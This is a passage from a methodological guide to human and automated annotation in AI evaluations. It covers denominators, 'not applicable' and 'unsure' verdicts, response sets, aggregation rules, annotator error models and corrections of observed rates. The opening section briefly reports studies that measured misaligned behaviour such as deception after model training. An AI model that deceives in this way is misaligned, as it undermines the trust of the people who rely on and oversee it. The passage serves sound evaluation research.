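The paper reports the two rates as shares of coherent answers, and they are 1.4 percentage points apart. As shares of all answers, they are 0.6 points apart. The upper bound assumes that every incoherent answer would have been misaligned if it had been coherent. That is very unlikely, but the bound shows how much the results leave unknown.

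Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and chose the denominator separately for each behaviour. They always excluded incoherent answers. They kept refusals in the denominator for four of the behaviours, including dangerous content and abusive language, because refusing is a good response in those cases. They excluded refusals for the other four, including hallucination (making up facts) and deception, because the judges had to compare the answer with a reference and a refusal gave them nothing to compare.

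Domingues and colleagues also reported how much training changed the rates of refusal and coherence. On average, the share of coherent answers from one model, Qwen3-8B, fell by 26.5 percentage points. At least 26.5% of its answers after training were therefore missing from the results, so the lower and upper bounds on its misalignment rate would be at least 26.5 percentage points apart. The researchers warn that the remaining answers are a "possibly skewed subset".

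### "Not applicable" in agreement measures

When calculating agreement, an evaluator can treat "not applicable" as a third answer, a missing verdict or a no. Suppose Anna and Ben judge two sets of 100 outputs. In the first set, it is hard to tell which outputs sidestep the tested behaviour, but the rest are easy to judge. In the second, the sidesteps are obvious, but the rest are hard to judge.

| | Sidesteps hard to recognise | Sidesteps obvious |
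|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 25 |
| Both say no | 35 | 25 |
| One says yes, the other no | 4 | 20 |
| Both say "not applicable" | 4 | 30 |
| Only one says "not applicable" | 12 | 0 |
| Kappa, third answer | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Kappa, missing verdict | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Kappa, counted as no | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Kappa for whether the question applies | 0.33 | 1.00 |

(The disagreements are split evenly, so that Anna and Ben give each answer equally often.)

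Treating "not applicable" as missing removes every output that Anna or Ben marked that way. If sidesteps are hard to recognise, this removes 12 disagreements and raises kappa from 0.72 to 0.90. If sidesteps are obvious, it removes 30 easy agreements and lowers kappa from 0.70 to 0.43.

Treating a sidestep as a third answer gives nearly the same kappa for both sets, although Anna and Ben have opposite problems. It is more informative to report one kappa for whether the question applies and another for the yes-or-no verdicts on outputs where both thought it did. If the success rate counts sidesteps as failures, the evaluator should also report the kappa that treats them as no, because it measures agreement on the verdicts used to calculate that rate.

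If "not applicable" is treated as missing, an output that gets one "yes" and two "not applicable" answers from three annotators has only one verdict. Krippendorff's alpha excludes such an output, so it doesn't count the disagreement about whether the question applies.

In *VABench*, three annotators first voted on whether an attempt contained an error. If at least two said it did, all three, including any annotator who had seen no error, judged how the model had dealt with it. Kappa for the three criteria about errors was between 0.95 and 0.98. *VABench* reports no agreement figure for the initial vote, which determined the attempts counted in the rates for those criteria.

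## What if an annotator cannot decide?

Sometimes a question applies to an output, but the annotator can't choose between yes and no. "Not applicable" doesn't cover this case, because it is for outputs that leave nothing to judge. The 2017 translation study had no option for unsure annotators, so an annotator who was unsure about a French verb had to pick an answer anyway. Other evaluators tell unsure annotators which answer to give, let them say they are unsure, or let them mark both answers. The best rule depends on why the annotator is unsure.

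### Three reasons for hesitating

Suppose the question is "Does the reply give medical advice?" An annotator might hesitate for any of these reasons:

- The annotator lacks knowledge or attention. If the reply is "Try a Rennie after dinner", someone who has never heard of Rennie can't tell that the chatbot is recommending an antacid.
- The output is borderline. "Most people feel better after some rest" is somewhere between general information and advice.
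- The question allows both answers. "Ask a pharmacist about antacids" is medical advice if the term includes telling people where to get help, but not if it covers only treatments.

The Rennie question has a correct answer, so the annotator should look it up or pass the reply to someone who knows. More knowledge won't settle the borderline reply about rest, so the evaluator needs a rule for close cases, ideally with examples. For the pharmacist reply, the evaluator should define "medical advice" more precisely or, if that is impossible, accept both answers.

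*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons a task can lack a single correct answer. The task can be ambiguous, because the annotator has too little context, or vague, because a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. For example, "Yes, take it" is ambiguous if the annotator can't see whether the user asked about a tablet or a job offer. Showing the annotator the rest of the conversation would resolve this ambiguity, while resolving vagueness requires a better definition of the concept.

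### What a forced choice hides

The simplest rule is to make annotators choose yes or no every time, which prevents them from skipping outputs to save effort. In the brand surveys by Dolnicar and colleagues, answers were least stable when people could ignore any attribute. But a forced choice also makes a guess look the same as a confident answer.

Guesses distort the reported rate most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 80 of 100 replies are easy to judge, and four of those 80 contain medical advice. If annotators toss a coin for the other 20, they will add about ten yes verdicts. The reported rate will be about 14%, compared with 5% among the easy replies, and most of the yes verdicts will be guesses.

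People who can't decide may also consistently favour one answer. Suppose two teams judge whether 100 chatbot replies contain medical advice. Both teams think that the same 30 replies clearly do, the same 40 clearly don't, and either answer would be reasonable for the other 30. The first team says no to all 30 of these because it doesn't want to accuse a chatbot without clear evidence. The second team would rather be too strict than miss a violation, so it says yes to them all. The table compares this with three other ways of handling the same replies.

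| Treatment of the 30 unclear replies | Yes rate, first team | Yes rate, second team | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team says no, second says yes | 30% | 60% | 70% | 0.44 |
| Both toss coins (average result) | 45% | 45% | 85% | 0.70 |
| Both follow "if in doubt, say no" | 30% | 30% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Both follow "if in doubt, say yes" | 60% | 60% | 100% | 1.00 |

In the top row, one team reports twice as many violations as the other, although the teams don't disagree about any of the replies. Training the teams more in recognising medical advice would not reduce this difference, because they already recognise it equally well.

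### Telling annotators which answer to give

A default rule such as "if in doubt, say no" makes all annotators treat doubt the same way. In the example, either default produces perfect agreement, but the yes rate is 30% if annotators default to "no" and 60% if they default to "yes". High agreement is therefore not evidence that the evaluator chose a suitable default.

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a default when people answered questions about AI-generated images. It measures how well an image matches its prompt, using questions about each part of the prompt, such as "Are there three dogs?" A computer model usually answers them. To check several such models, the researchers had graduate students answer 1,029 questions about 126 images. Some questions offered yes or no, and others offered four choices and "None of the above".

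The instructions said to answer "no" in ambiguous cases. For example, if the question was "Is there a man?" and the image showed a person who might or might not be a man, the answer was no. Two students answered each question, and alpha was 0.88.

Hu and colleagues did not test the questions without the default, so we can't tell how much it contributed to this. The same group of students also rated from 1 to 5 how well images matched their prompts, with an alpha of 0.67. Those instructions also had a default, which was to count anything unrecognisable as missing, so simply having a default can't explain the difference between 0.67 and 0.88.

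Answering "no" when in doubt lowers an image generator's score on *TIFA*, because its yes-or-no questions are written so that "yes" is the right answer for a faithful image. If annotators could clearly answer "yes" to 70 of 100 such questions and "no" to 20, defaulting to "no" on the other 10 would give the generator 70%, while defaulting to "yes" would give it 80%. Defaulting to "no" would lower the score more for a generator that draws many vague shapes than for one that draws clear but wrong objects.

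This strictness may be what the evaluator wants, since an image probably hasn't followed the prompt "a man" very well if nobody can tell whether it shows one. But the same instruction would be lenient in a test like *EUDAIMONIA*, where yes means that a chatbot broke a rule, because answering no in doubtful cases would lower the violation rate. An evaluator should therefore choose the default answer based on which mistake would be worse, and report which default annotators used.

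A default can also reduce agreement if annotators are unsure about different outputs. Suppose Anna is certain that a blurred figure is a man, while Ben thinks it probably is. Both would say yes if forced to choose, but under *TIFA*'s rule Ben might say no because he isn't certain. The default works best when the instructions also specify how much doubt should trigger it.

Finally, an automated judge can look worse than it is if only the human annotators know which answer to give when they can't decide. Hu and colleagues compared the models' answers with the students' answers, and the best model matched 84.5% of them. The models saw only the image and the question, not the students' instructions. If a model answered yes about a person who might be a man, it would have been marked wrong for handling an unclear case differently.

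### Offering an "unsure" option

An "unsure" option separates guesses from confident judgements, but it measures something about the output only if different annotators are unsure about the same outputs. *Spot The Bot* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that annotators are often unsure about different ones.

Researchers recruited online workers to read conversations between two chatbots, mixed with conversations between two people. The workers labelled each participant "human", "bot" or "unsure". Two workers judged each excerpt, and the researchers calculated how often, when one worker chose a label, the other chose it too. The table shows the results for the human participants, the most convincing chatbot and the least convincing one.

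| Participant | Agreement on "human" | Agreement on "bot" | Agreement on "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 84% | 33% | 15% |
| Blender, the most convincing chatbot | 65% | 38% | 14% |
| DR, a deliberately weak chatbot | 29% | 85% | 17% |

Agreement on "unsure" ranged from 8% to 17% across the real people and the seven chatbots, of eight tested, for which the paper gives these figures. Deriu and colleagues put chance agreement at 33%, but that assumes workers chose the three labels equally often. They probably chose "unsure" less often, which would make chance agreement on it lower. Even so, one worker's "unsure" did little to predict whether another worker would be unsure about the same participant. The doubt may have come mostly from the individual worker, or workers may have differed in how much doubt they needed before choosing "unsure".

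Workers chose "unsure" less often when they saw longer excerpts, so some of their doubt probably came from having too little to read. An evaluator can fix this by showing more, but that also makes it harder for the chatbots to pass as human, since the researchers expected every chatbot to become recognisable eventually.

The evaluator still has to decide how to count "unsure". When Deriu and colleagues compared two chatbots in the same conversation, they ranked "unsure" between "human" and "bot". When they estimated how long each chatbot could go without being spotted, they counted "unsure" as "human", because the worker had not identified a bot.

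An evaluator can count undecided verdicts as successes, count them as failures or leave them out. This choice affects the success rate, as it does with sidestepping outputs, so it helps to publish the number of undecided verdicts.

#### Paying people to admit doubt

Annotators who earn the same for every answer have little reason to admit that they are guessing. If they earn the same for skipping an output, they have little reason to read carefully. One solution is to mix in test outputs with known answers and pay annotators according to how they do on those.

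Suppose annotators earn 10 cents for a correct answer to a test output, 7 cents for "unsure" and nothing for a wrong answer. If an annotator thinks an answer has probability *p* of being correct, they can expect to earn 10*p* cents on average by choosing it, so answering pays better than "unsure" only when *p* is above 70%. On a yes-or-no question, the payment for "unsure" has an effect only if it is more than 5 cents, because guessing at random earns 5 cents on average.

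This arithmetic assumes that annotators know how confident they should be and care mainly about the money. It also requires each test output to have a correct answer. Such a scheme may help when annotators lack knowledge or attention, but it makes no sense for replies where yes and no are both reasonable. Including those replies as test outputs would teach annotators to copy how the evaluator breaks ties.

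Rewarding annotators for deciding early can also make their answers less reliable. Deriu and colleagues tried a game in which workers saw one turn of a conversation at a time and decided when they were ready to identify each participant. Workers scored points for correct answers and lost points for opening more turns, and the winner received a bonus. Some always answered after a single exchange, which made their answers random, while others opened the whole conversation before deciding. Correcting this took so much adjustment that the researchers considered the game too unreliable for practical use and showed fixed-length excerpts instead.

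### Letting annotators mark every reasonable answer

An "unsure" label doesn't show whether the annotator can't find the answer or thinks both answers are right. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking annotators to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They call the marked answers a *response set*. For a yes-or-no question, the response set can be yes, no, or both.

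The two teams in the earlier example would give identical response sets for all 100 replies. An evaluator could then report that 30% of the replies clearly contain medical advice and that another 30% could be judged either way.

Much of the theory is in an early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025). It breaks an annotator's verdict down into three stages:

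1. The annotator has a stable response set, which is what they would mark if they worked carefully.
2. Because of mistakes or lapses of attention, the response set they actually mark may be different.
3. If the evaluator allows only one answer, anyone whose response set contains both has to pick one.

In the paper's notation, the result for one output is

O = F(Eθ)

where θ contains the shares of annotators with each stable response set, E describes how often mistakes change one set into another, and F describes how people choose one answer from the set. O contains the final shares of yes and no.

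Suppose 100 annotators give a yes-or-no judgement of the reply "Ask a pharmacist about antacids". On a careful reading, 30 of them would accept either answer, but 10 of those 30 overlook the case for yes and so accept only no. The other 20 still accept both answers, and 5 of them choose yes when they have to pick.

| Stage | Yes only | No only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading (θ) | 30 | 40 | 30 |
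| After mistakes (Eθ) | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Forced choice (O) | 35 | 65 | not allowed |

The evaluator sees only that 35% said yes, although 60% would have considered yes reasonable on a careful reading. Collecting more forced choices cannot reveal this, because the same 35% could come from 35 annotators who accept only yes and 65 who accept only no, or from 5 who accept only yes, 35 who accept only no, and 60 who accept both and split evenly.

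Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if annotators make no mistakes, an evaluator can recover their response sets from single answers only if every possible set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough, as long as annotators must choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. This "maybe" is narrower than "unsure", so an annotator who doesn't know what Rennie is should not choose it.

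The model assumes that all human annotators make mistakes at the same rates on a given output and break ties in the same way. Pooling the verdicts of the two teams above would violate that assumption. But the model allows an automated judge to break ties differently from people, which is the paper's main concern.

### How forced choices can favour the wrong automated judge

Evaluators usually choose an automated judge by checking how often its verdicts match human ones. Suppose the humans are the first team, which says no to all 30 unclear replies, and there are two judges to choose from:

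- Judge A has the same opinions as the humans but says yes to the unclear replies. It matches 70 of the 100 human verdicts.
- Judge B gets 20 of the 70 clear replies wrong but says no to the unclear ones. It matches 80.

The usual check would select B. But if humans could mark both answers, they would consider all of A's verdicts reasonable and only 80 of B's.

The early version of the paper looks for this problem in real data by having five language models judge the toxicity of comments in the Civil Comments dataset. The human labels were single choices, and the researchers could recover only three categories from the data: "very toxic", "toxic", and a combined category for "not toxic" and "hard to say". Nobody had collected response sets, so the researchers tried a range of values for β, the probability that someone whose answer fell in the combined category would also have accepted "toxic".

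A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the people would have included "toxic" in their response set. The table shows how often the selected judge agreed with the humans' decision. The usual method selects the judge that most often matches the most common human answer. The response-set method selects the judge with the smallest average squared difference between its response-set probabilities and the humans'.

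| β | Judge selected by the usual method | Judge selected by the response-set method | Best available judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 96% | 100% |

The usual method selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet every time. At a β of 0.3, Mistral Small would have been the better choice. Claude's result was about 34% lower (55% compared with 84%), which is the figure in the early version's abstract. At a β of 0.4, the loss would be 58%. At 0.2 or lower, the usual method selected the best judge and the response-set method did worse.

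The argument against the usual method therefore depends on how often people would have accepted "toxic" as a second answer. Guerdan and colleagues argued that values of 0.3 or more were plausible because the two models closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. The other three models had values between 0.04 and 0.11. Models' response sets are only indirect evidence about people's, especially because the study examines how people and models can treat ambiguity differently.

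The final version has much broader evidence, from 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In these tests, the standard approach selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This figure replaces the earlier 34%. It is the largest gap, so it doesn't show how much worse the selected judges would typically perform.

In the early version's simulations, human mistakes affected the choice of judge less than tie-breaking did. This makes sense because human mistakes add errors to every judge's comparison, whereas the way a judge breaks ties can help or hurt that judge alone. Mistakes greatly affected the estimated share of outputs with the behaviour, especially when they tended to favour one answer.

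The simulations also suggest that a fully specified question can reduce the number of human verdicts needed. Judges selected using one human verdict per output on such a question were about as good as those selected using three per output on a question that forced people to break ties.

#### Does a forced choice underestimate toxicity?

Guerdan and colleagues also found that forced choices underestimated how common toxicity was, compared with response sets. If a share *P* of people choose "toxic" and a share β of the rest would also accept it, the share who find it reasonable is

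P + β(1 − P)

If 40% of people call a comment toxic, a β of 0.3 raises this share to 58%, which is above the 50% cut-off. Without mistakes, the share is never lower than *P*, so a forced choice gives the same estimate or a lower one.

Whether this is an underestimate depends on what the evaluator wants to count. Forced choices count too few cases if yes only has to be a reasonable answer, and too many if it has to be the only reasonable answer. In the example with 100 annotators, 35% say yes when forced to choose, while 60% would accept yes and 30% would accept only yes.

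The effect is also larger when more outputs fall just below the cut-off. In the toxicity data, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments. That increase could only reclassify comments that between 47% and 50% of people had called toxic, so many comments must have been in that range.

### Removing disputed items

Evaluators sometimes keep only the outputs on which annotators agreed. If they then calculate agreement from the same verdicts, the result is meaningless. Three people who answered by tossing coins would all agree on about a quarter of the outputs, and removing the rest would give them perfect agreement.

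Wiles and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of image generators. They selected "reliable prompts" using the three formats in which annotators judged one image at a time. They kept a prompt only if its disagreement was less than half of the maximum for every generator in each of these formats. They also removed cases where all the graded ratings were "unsure". They then measured agreement in the side-by-side format, which they had not used to select prompts.

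| | Collected prompts | Designed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts before removal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts after removal | 531 | 725 |
| Side-by-side alpha before | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Side-by-side alpha after | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Removing nearly half of the collected prompts raised alpha by only 0.02, and removing more than a quarter of the designed prompts raised it by 0.05. Disagreement in one format therefore only weakly predicted disagreement in another, so most of the disagreement about which of two images was better must have had other causes.

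Removing those prompts made the formats more consistent about which generator was better. On the designed prompts that remained, all the formats gave the same result. But Wiles and colleagues acknowledged that the remaining prompts might be easier and that they might have removed meaningful ones. Users may care whether a generator can draw a "futuristic sculpture" even if they disagree about what looks futuristic.

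Removing whole prompts at least keeps the test the same for every generator. A generator whose images are hard to interpret could score higher if disputed images were removed one at a time, just as excluding sidesteps can raise the score of a system that avoids hard items.

In the example with the two teams, removing the 30 unclear replies would give a yes rate of 30 out of 70, or 43%. That rate describes only the clear replies, though it could be mistaken for a reasonable compromise between 30% and 60%. Reporting that 30% were clearly yes, 40% clearly no and 30% unclear would be more informative.

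Disputed items are most useful in a pilot, when the evaluator can still supply missing information or define a vague term. If some replies remain unclear, the evaluator can keep them in the test and decide how to count them before seeing which system that decision favours.

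## How are several verdicts combined, and how far can errors move the result?

When several annotators judge the same output, the evaluator usually combines their verdicts into one using an *aggregation rule*. The choice of rule affects only the outputs on which annotators disagree, so it matters most when there are many such outputs. No rule can correct a mistake that all the annotators make. When a behaviour is rare, even a small error rate can make the reported rate several times the true rate.

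### Majority, unanimity and any yes

With three annotators, an evaluator can require a yes from at least two of them, from all three, or from any one. Suppose each annotator gets 10% of outputs wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two annotators are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three are (0.1³ = 0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. Requiring all three to say yes produces fewer false yeses than majority voting but more false noes, and accepting a yes from any one has the opposite effect.

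| Final yes requires | Behaviour present, final verdict no | Behaviour absent, final verdict yes |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator working alone | 10% | 10% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any one | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three verdicts to be yes makes sense when a false accusation would do serious harm. Requiring only one yes suits a first search for dangerous outputs, if someone will check the results afterwards.

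The gap between the success rates under "any one" and "all three" equals the share of outputs that received both a yes and another answer. In the 2017 translation study, all three annotators agreed on 89% of translations, so the choice of rule could move the overall success rate by at most 11 percentage points. For syntactic items, they agreed on 81%, so the choice could move the rate by at most 19 points.

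In *VABench*, a test of AI models that control robot arms, three annotators gave 87,696 yes-or-no verdicts on 29,232 items, each of which was one criterion applied to one recorded attempt. They were unanimous on 95.7% of the items and split two to one on the other 1,259. When the researchers recalculated every result under all three rules for combining verdicts, a model's average over the nine criteria varied by at most 6.25 points, and the same three models stayed at the top.

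One criterion, careful analysis just before the robot touches an object, accounted for 424 of the 1,259 split votes, and the leading model on it depended on the voting rule. Under majority voting, Opus-5 led GPT-5.6-sol by 77.9% to 74.6%, a difference of only nine attempts out of 280 per model. When all three annotators had to say yes, GPT-5.6-sol led with 62.5%. At least 44 of Opus-5's successes under majority voting rested on a two-to-one vote, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6-sol.

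### Mistakes that annotators share

The 2.8% figure assumes that when one annotator misjudges an output, the others are no more likely than usual to misjudge it. But outputs that mislead one person often mislead others. If none of the three annotators knows that Rennie is an antacid, for example, they will all miss that a chatbot has recommended a medicine. Unclear instructions can also lead all three to make the same mistake.

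Suppose each annotator still gets 10% of outputs wrong, but half of those mistakes are on outputs that everyone misreads.

| | All mistakes independent | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Majority's error rate | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Outputs on which all three agree | 73% | 86% |

When annotators share mistakes, the majority's error rate doubles and the annotators agree more often. Adding annotators would not help much, because even a hundred would misread the same 5% of outputs.

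Majority voting can increase errors when most annotators misjudge the same kind of output. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. If three judges independently recognised 96% of valid feedback and 25% of invalid feedback, a majority vote would reject only 16% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever any judge objected would catch 58% of it and still accept 88% of the valid feedback. The study found that a similar rule, a "minority veto", worked better than majority voting, although the judges' poor recognition of invalid feedback still limited it.

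Annotators can also share a bias because they have all seen the same irrelevant information. In *VABench*, they could see whether the robot had completed its task. The researchers compared this result with the annotators' verdicts on analysis before contact in 1,680 attempts, and the two matched 82% of the time. Annotators credited the analysis in 185 failed attempts and did not credit it in 116 successful ones, so they were not simply copying the result. It could still have swayed them in close cases.

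### Discussing disagreements

Annotators can instead discuss the outputs they disagree on until they reach a consensus, or another person can decide. Discussion works well for slips, because one annotator can point out a word that the other missed. It doesn't correct shared mistakes, since the annotators have no disagreement to discuss. The most confident person may also win the discussion. If both answers are reasonable, as in the cases that Guerdan and colleagues studied, a consensus may hide the fact that they are.

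Evaluators should calculate agreement from the verdicts that annotators gave before the discussion. Afterwards, agreement is 100% by design.

### Estimating each annotator's accuracy

In a large project, some annotators will be more accurate than others, and an evaluator may want to give their verdicts more weight. This is easy if the evaluator knows the correct answers for some outputs. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do it without knowing any correct answers. They applied the method to errors in patient records.

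For yes-or-no verdicts, the method estimates two numbers for each annotator. *Sensitivity* is the share of outputs with the behaviour to which the annotator says yes. *Specificity* is the share of outputs without the behaviour to which the annotator says no. The calculation goes back and forth between the annotators and the outputs:

1. Give each output a provisional probability of containing the behaviour, such as the share of its annotators who said yes.
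2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common the behaviour is and how accurate each annotator is. If the probabilities add up to 40 over all the outputs Ben judged, and to 30 over those to which he said yes, his estimated sensitivity is 30/40, or 75%.
3. Recalculate the probability for each output, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

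Step 3 starts with the odds that any given output contains the behaviour. It multiplies these odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for each yes and by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for each no.

Suppose half of all outputs contain the behaviour, so the odds start at 1. Anna has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, while Ben and Carla have 70% for both. Anna says yes to an output, and the other two say no. The odds become

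1 × (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70)² = 3.5

which is a probability of 78%. The final verdict is therefore yes, although two of the three annotators said no. If only 10% of outputs contained the behaviour, the same verdicts would give a probability of 28%, and the final verdict would be no.

Dawid and Skene called the procedure a "slow but sure" way of finding the best-fitting estimates. But the accuracy of those estimates depends on the model, which assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and that each is equally accurate on all outputs of the same kind. If Ben and Carla share a misunderstanding, they will often agree with each other and disagree with Anna, and the method may then rate Anna as the inaccurate one.

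With only three annotators, the data cannot reveal this problem. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The method needs all seven to estimate its seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and how common the behaviour is), so none are left to test whether the annotators' mistakes are independent.

### High agreement and different gaps

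*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compares two systems that answer questions about 24 research papers. The first uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the papers for relevant passages and writes an answer from them. The second uses a wiki that a language model compiled from the papers in advance.

Two annotators judged whether the cited text supported each of 100 claims, 50 from each system. They agreed on 94, with a kappa of 0.81.

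| | RAG claims supported | Wiki claims supported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 78% | 78% | 0 points |
| Second annotator | 78% | 86% | 8 points |

With 50 claims per system, each claim counts for 2 percentage points. The second annotator accepted four more wiki claims than the first and the same number of RAG claims. Those four claims were enough to produce an 8-point gap between the systems, and six disagreements could have moved the gap by as much as 12 points. The 8-point gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.30), so the study does not show that either system's claims are better supported.

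Cochran had planned to settle the six disagreements but instead reported each annotator's results separately. A single consensus figure would have hidden how much the gap depended on the annotator.

### How errors change a success rate

Errors also affect the success rate of a single system:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The observed rate includes both the real cases that the annotator finds and the false alarms. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 1% of 10,000 replies, and an annotator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The annotator will find 90 of the 100 violations and wrongly report 297 (3%) of the other 9,900 replies. The observed rate is therefore 387 out of 10,000, or 3.9%.

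About 97% of these verdicts are correct, but the observed rate is nearly four times the true rate, and more than three quarters of the reported violations are false alarms. The same annotator would distort a higher rate much less, in proportion:

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 11.7% |
| 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 46.5% |
| 90% | 81.3% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the point at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

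(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

Here, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 23% and too low when it is above 23%.

Errors also make systems look more alike. If a second chatbot breaks the rule in 2% of replies, its observed rate will be 4.7%. It breaks the rule twice as often as the first but appears to break it only about 22% more often.

Combining verdicts can reduce the distortion, depending on how independent the annotators' errors are. The next table shows the observed rate for the first chatbot if three annotators judge every reply.

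| Final yes requires | Errors independent | All three make the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| Majority | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| All three | 0.7% | 3.9% |

### Correcting the observed rate

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, an evaluator can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the chatbot, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language models used as judges, and the same arithmetic applies to human annotators.

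The correction has several conditions:

- Sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the annotator says yes equally often whether or not the behaviour is there, and the formula divides by zero.
- The evaluator must measure both on outputs whose correct answers are known, for example because experts have checked them carefully.
- Both must be the same for those outputs as for the outputs whose rate the evaluator wants to correct.
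- If the evaluator combines several verdicts, the two numbers must describe the combined verdict rather than one annotator's.

The corrected rate can also come out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for an automatic classifier that labelled pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar. In a test sample, the classifier correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false-alarm rate was 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. This threshold is based on only three errors, and the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 9%.

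That uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. According to Lee and colleagues, its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity and n the number of outputs judged. The evaluator measured the specificity on m₀ outputs without the behaviour and the sensitivity on m₁ outputs with it.

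Suppose the evaluator of the chatbot measured specificity on 500 replies without a violation and sensitivity on 100 replies with one. The uncorrected rate is 3.9%, with a margin of error of ±0.4 points, so its 95% interval is narrow but far from the true rate. The corrected rate is 1.0%, with a margin of ±1.8 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.8%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity. Measuring it on 5,000 replies would reduce the margin to ±0.7 points, whereas measuring the sensitivity on more violations would hardly change the margin.

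Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot and then checking more of whichever kind of output contributes most to the uncertainty. When the behaviour is rare, these are usually outputs that don't show it, which are also the easiest to find.

### When error rates differ between systems

The correction can make a comparison of two systems worse if the evaluator uses the same sensitivity and specificity for both when these rates differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this using biology questions with known answers. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the questions, and a third, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

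| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The uncorrected verdicts favoured the wrong model, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the mistake much larger. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

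PPI++ starts with the success rate in the sample whose correct answers are known, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's yes rate on all outputs and on the sample. The fraction is smaller when the judge is worse, which keeps the estimate closer to the sample's success rate. PPI++ was the only method in the table that put the right model ahead, although it overestimated the lead.

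Human annotators' error rates can differ between systems too. For example, annotators might overlook a violation more easily in one chatbot's long replies than in another's short ones. An evaluator comparing systems should therefore check some outputs from each.

### More annotators or more outputs?

An evaluator who can pay for 900 verdicts could get one verdict on each of 900 outputs or three on each of 300. If the evaluator wants the average share of yes verdicts, its variance with N outputs and K annotators per output is

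between/N + within/(N × K)

"Between" is how much outputs differ in the share of people who would say yes to them. "Within" is how much people differ about the same output. With a fixed budget of B = N × K verdicts, the variance becomes

(K × between + within) / B

For a fixed total number of verdicts, the margin of error is smallest when K, the number of verdicts per output, is 1. For example, if half of all verdicts are yes and two annotators agree 90% of the time, the variance is 0.20 between outputs and 0.05 within them. The margin of error is then ±3.3 points with one verdict on each of 900 outputs, and ±5.3 points with three verdicts on each of 300. Riley and colleagues reached the same conclusion for rankings of translation systems.

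*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that the answer depends on what the evaluator measures. The researchers used real datasets to simulate comparisons between two AI models, one whose answers followed the same distribution as the human annotators' and one whose answers contained added noise. They looked for the smallest number of human verdicts needed to tell the models apart at the 5% significance level. The table shows results for three of the datasets.

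| Dataset | Matching the most common answer | Matching the full split of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 verdicts, 1 per item | 1,000 verdicts, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 verdicts, 1 per item | 500 verdicts, 80 per item |
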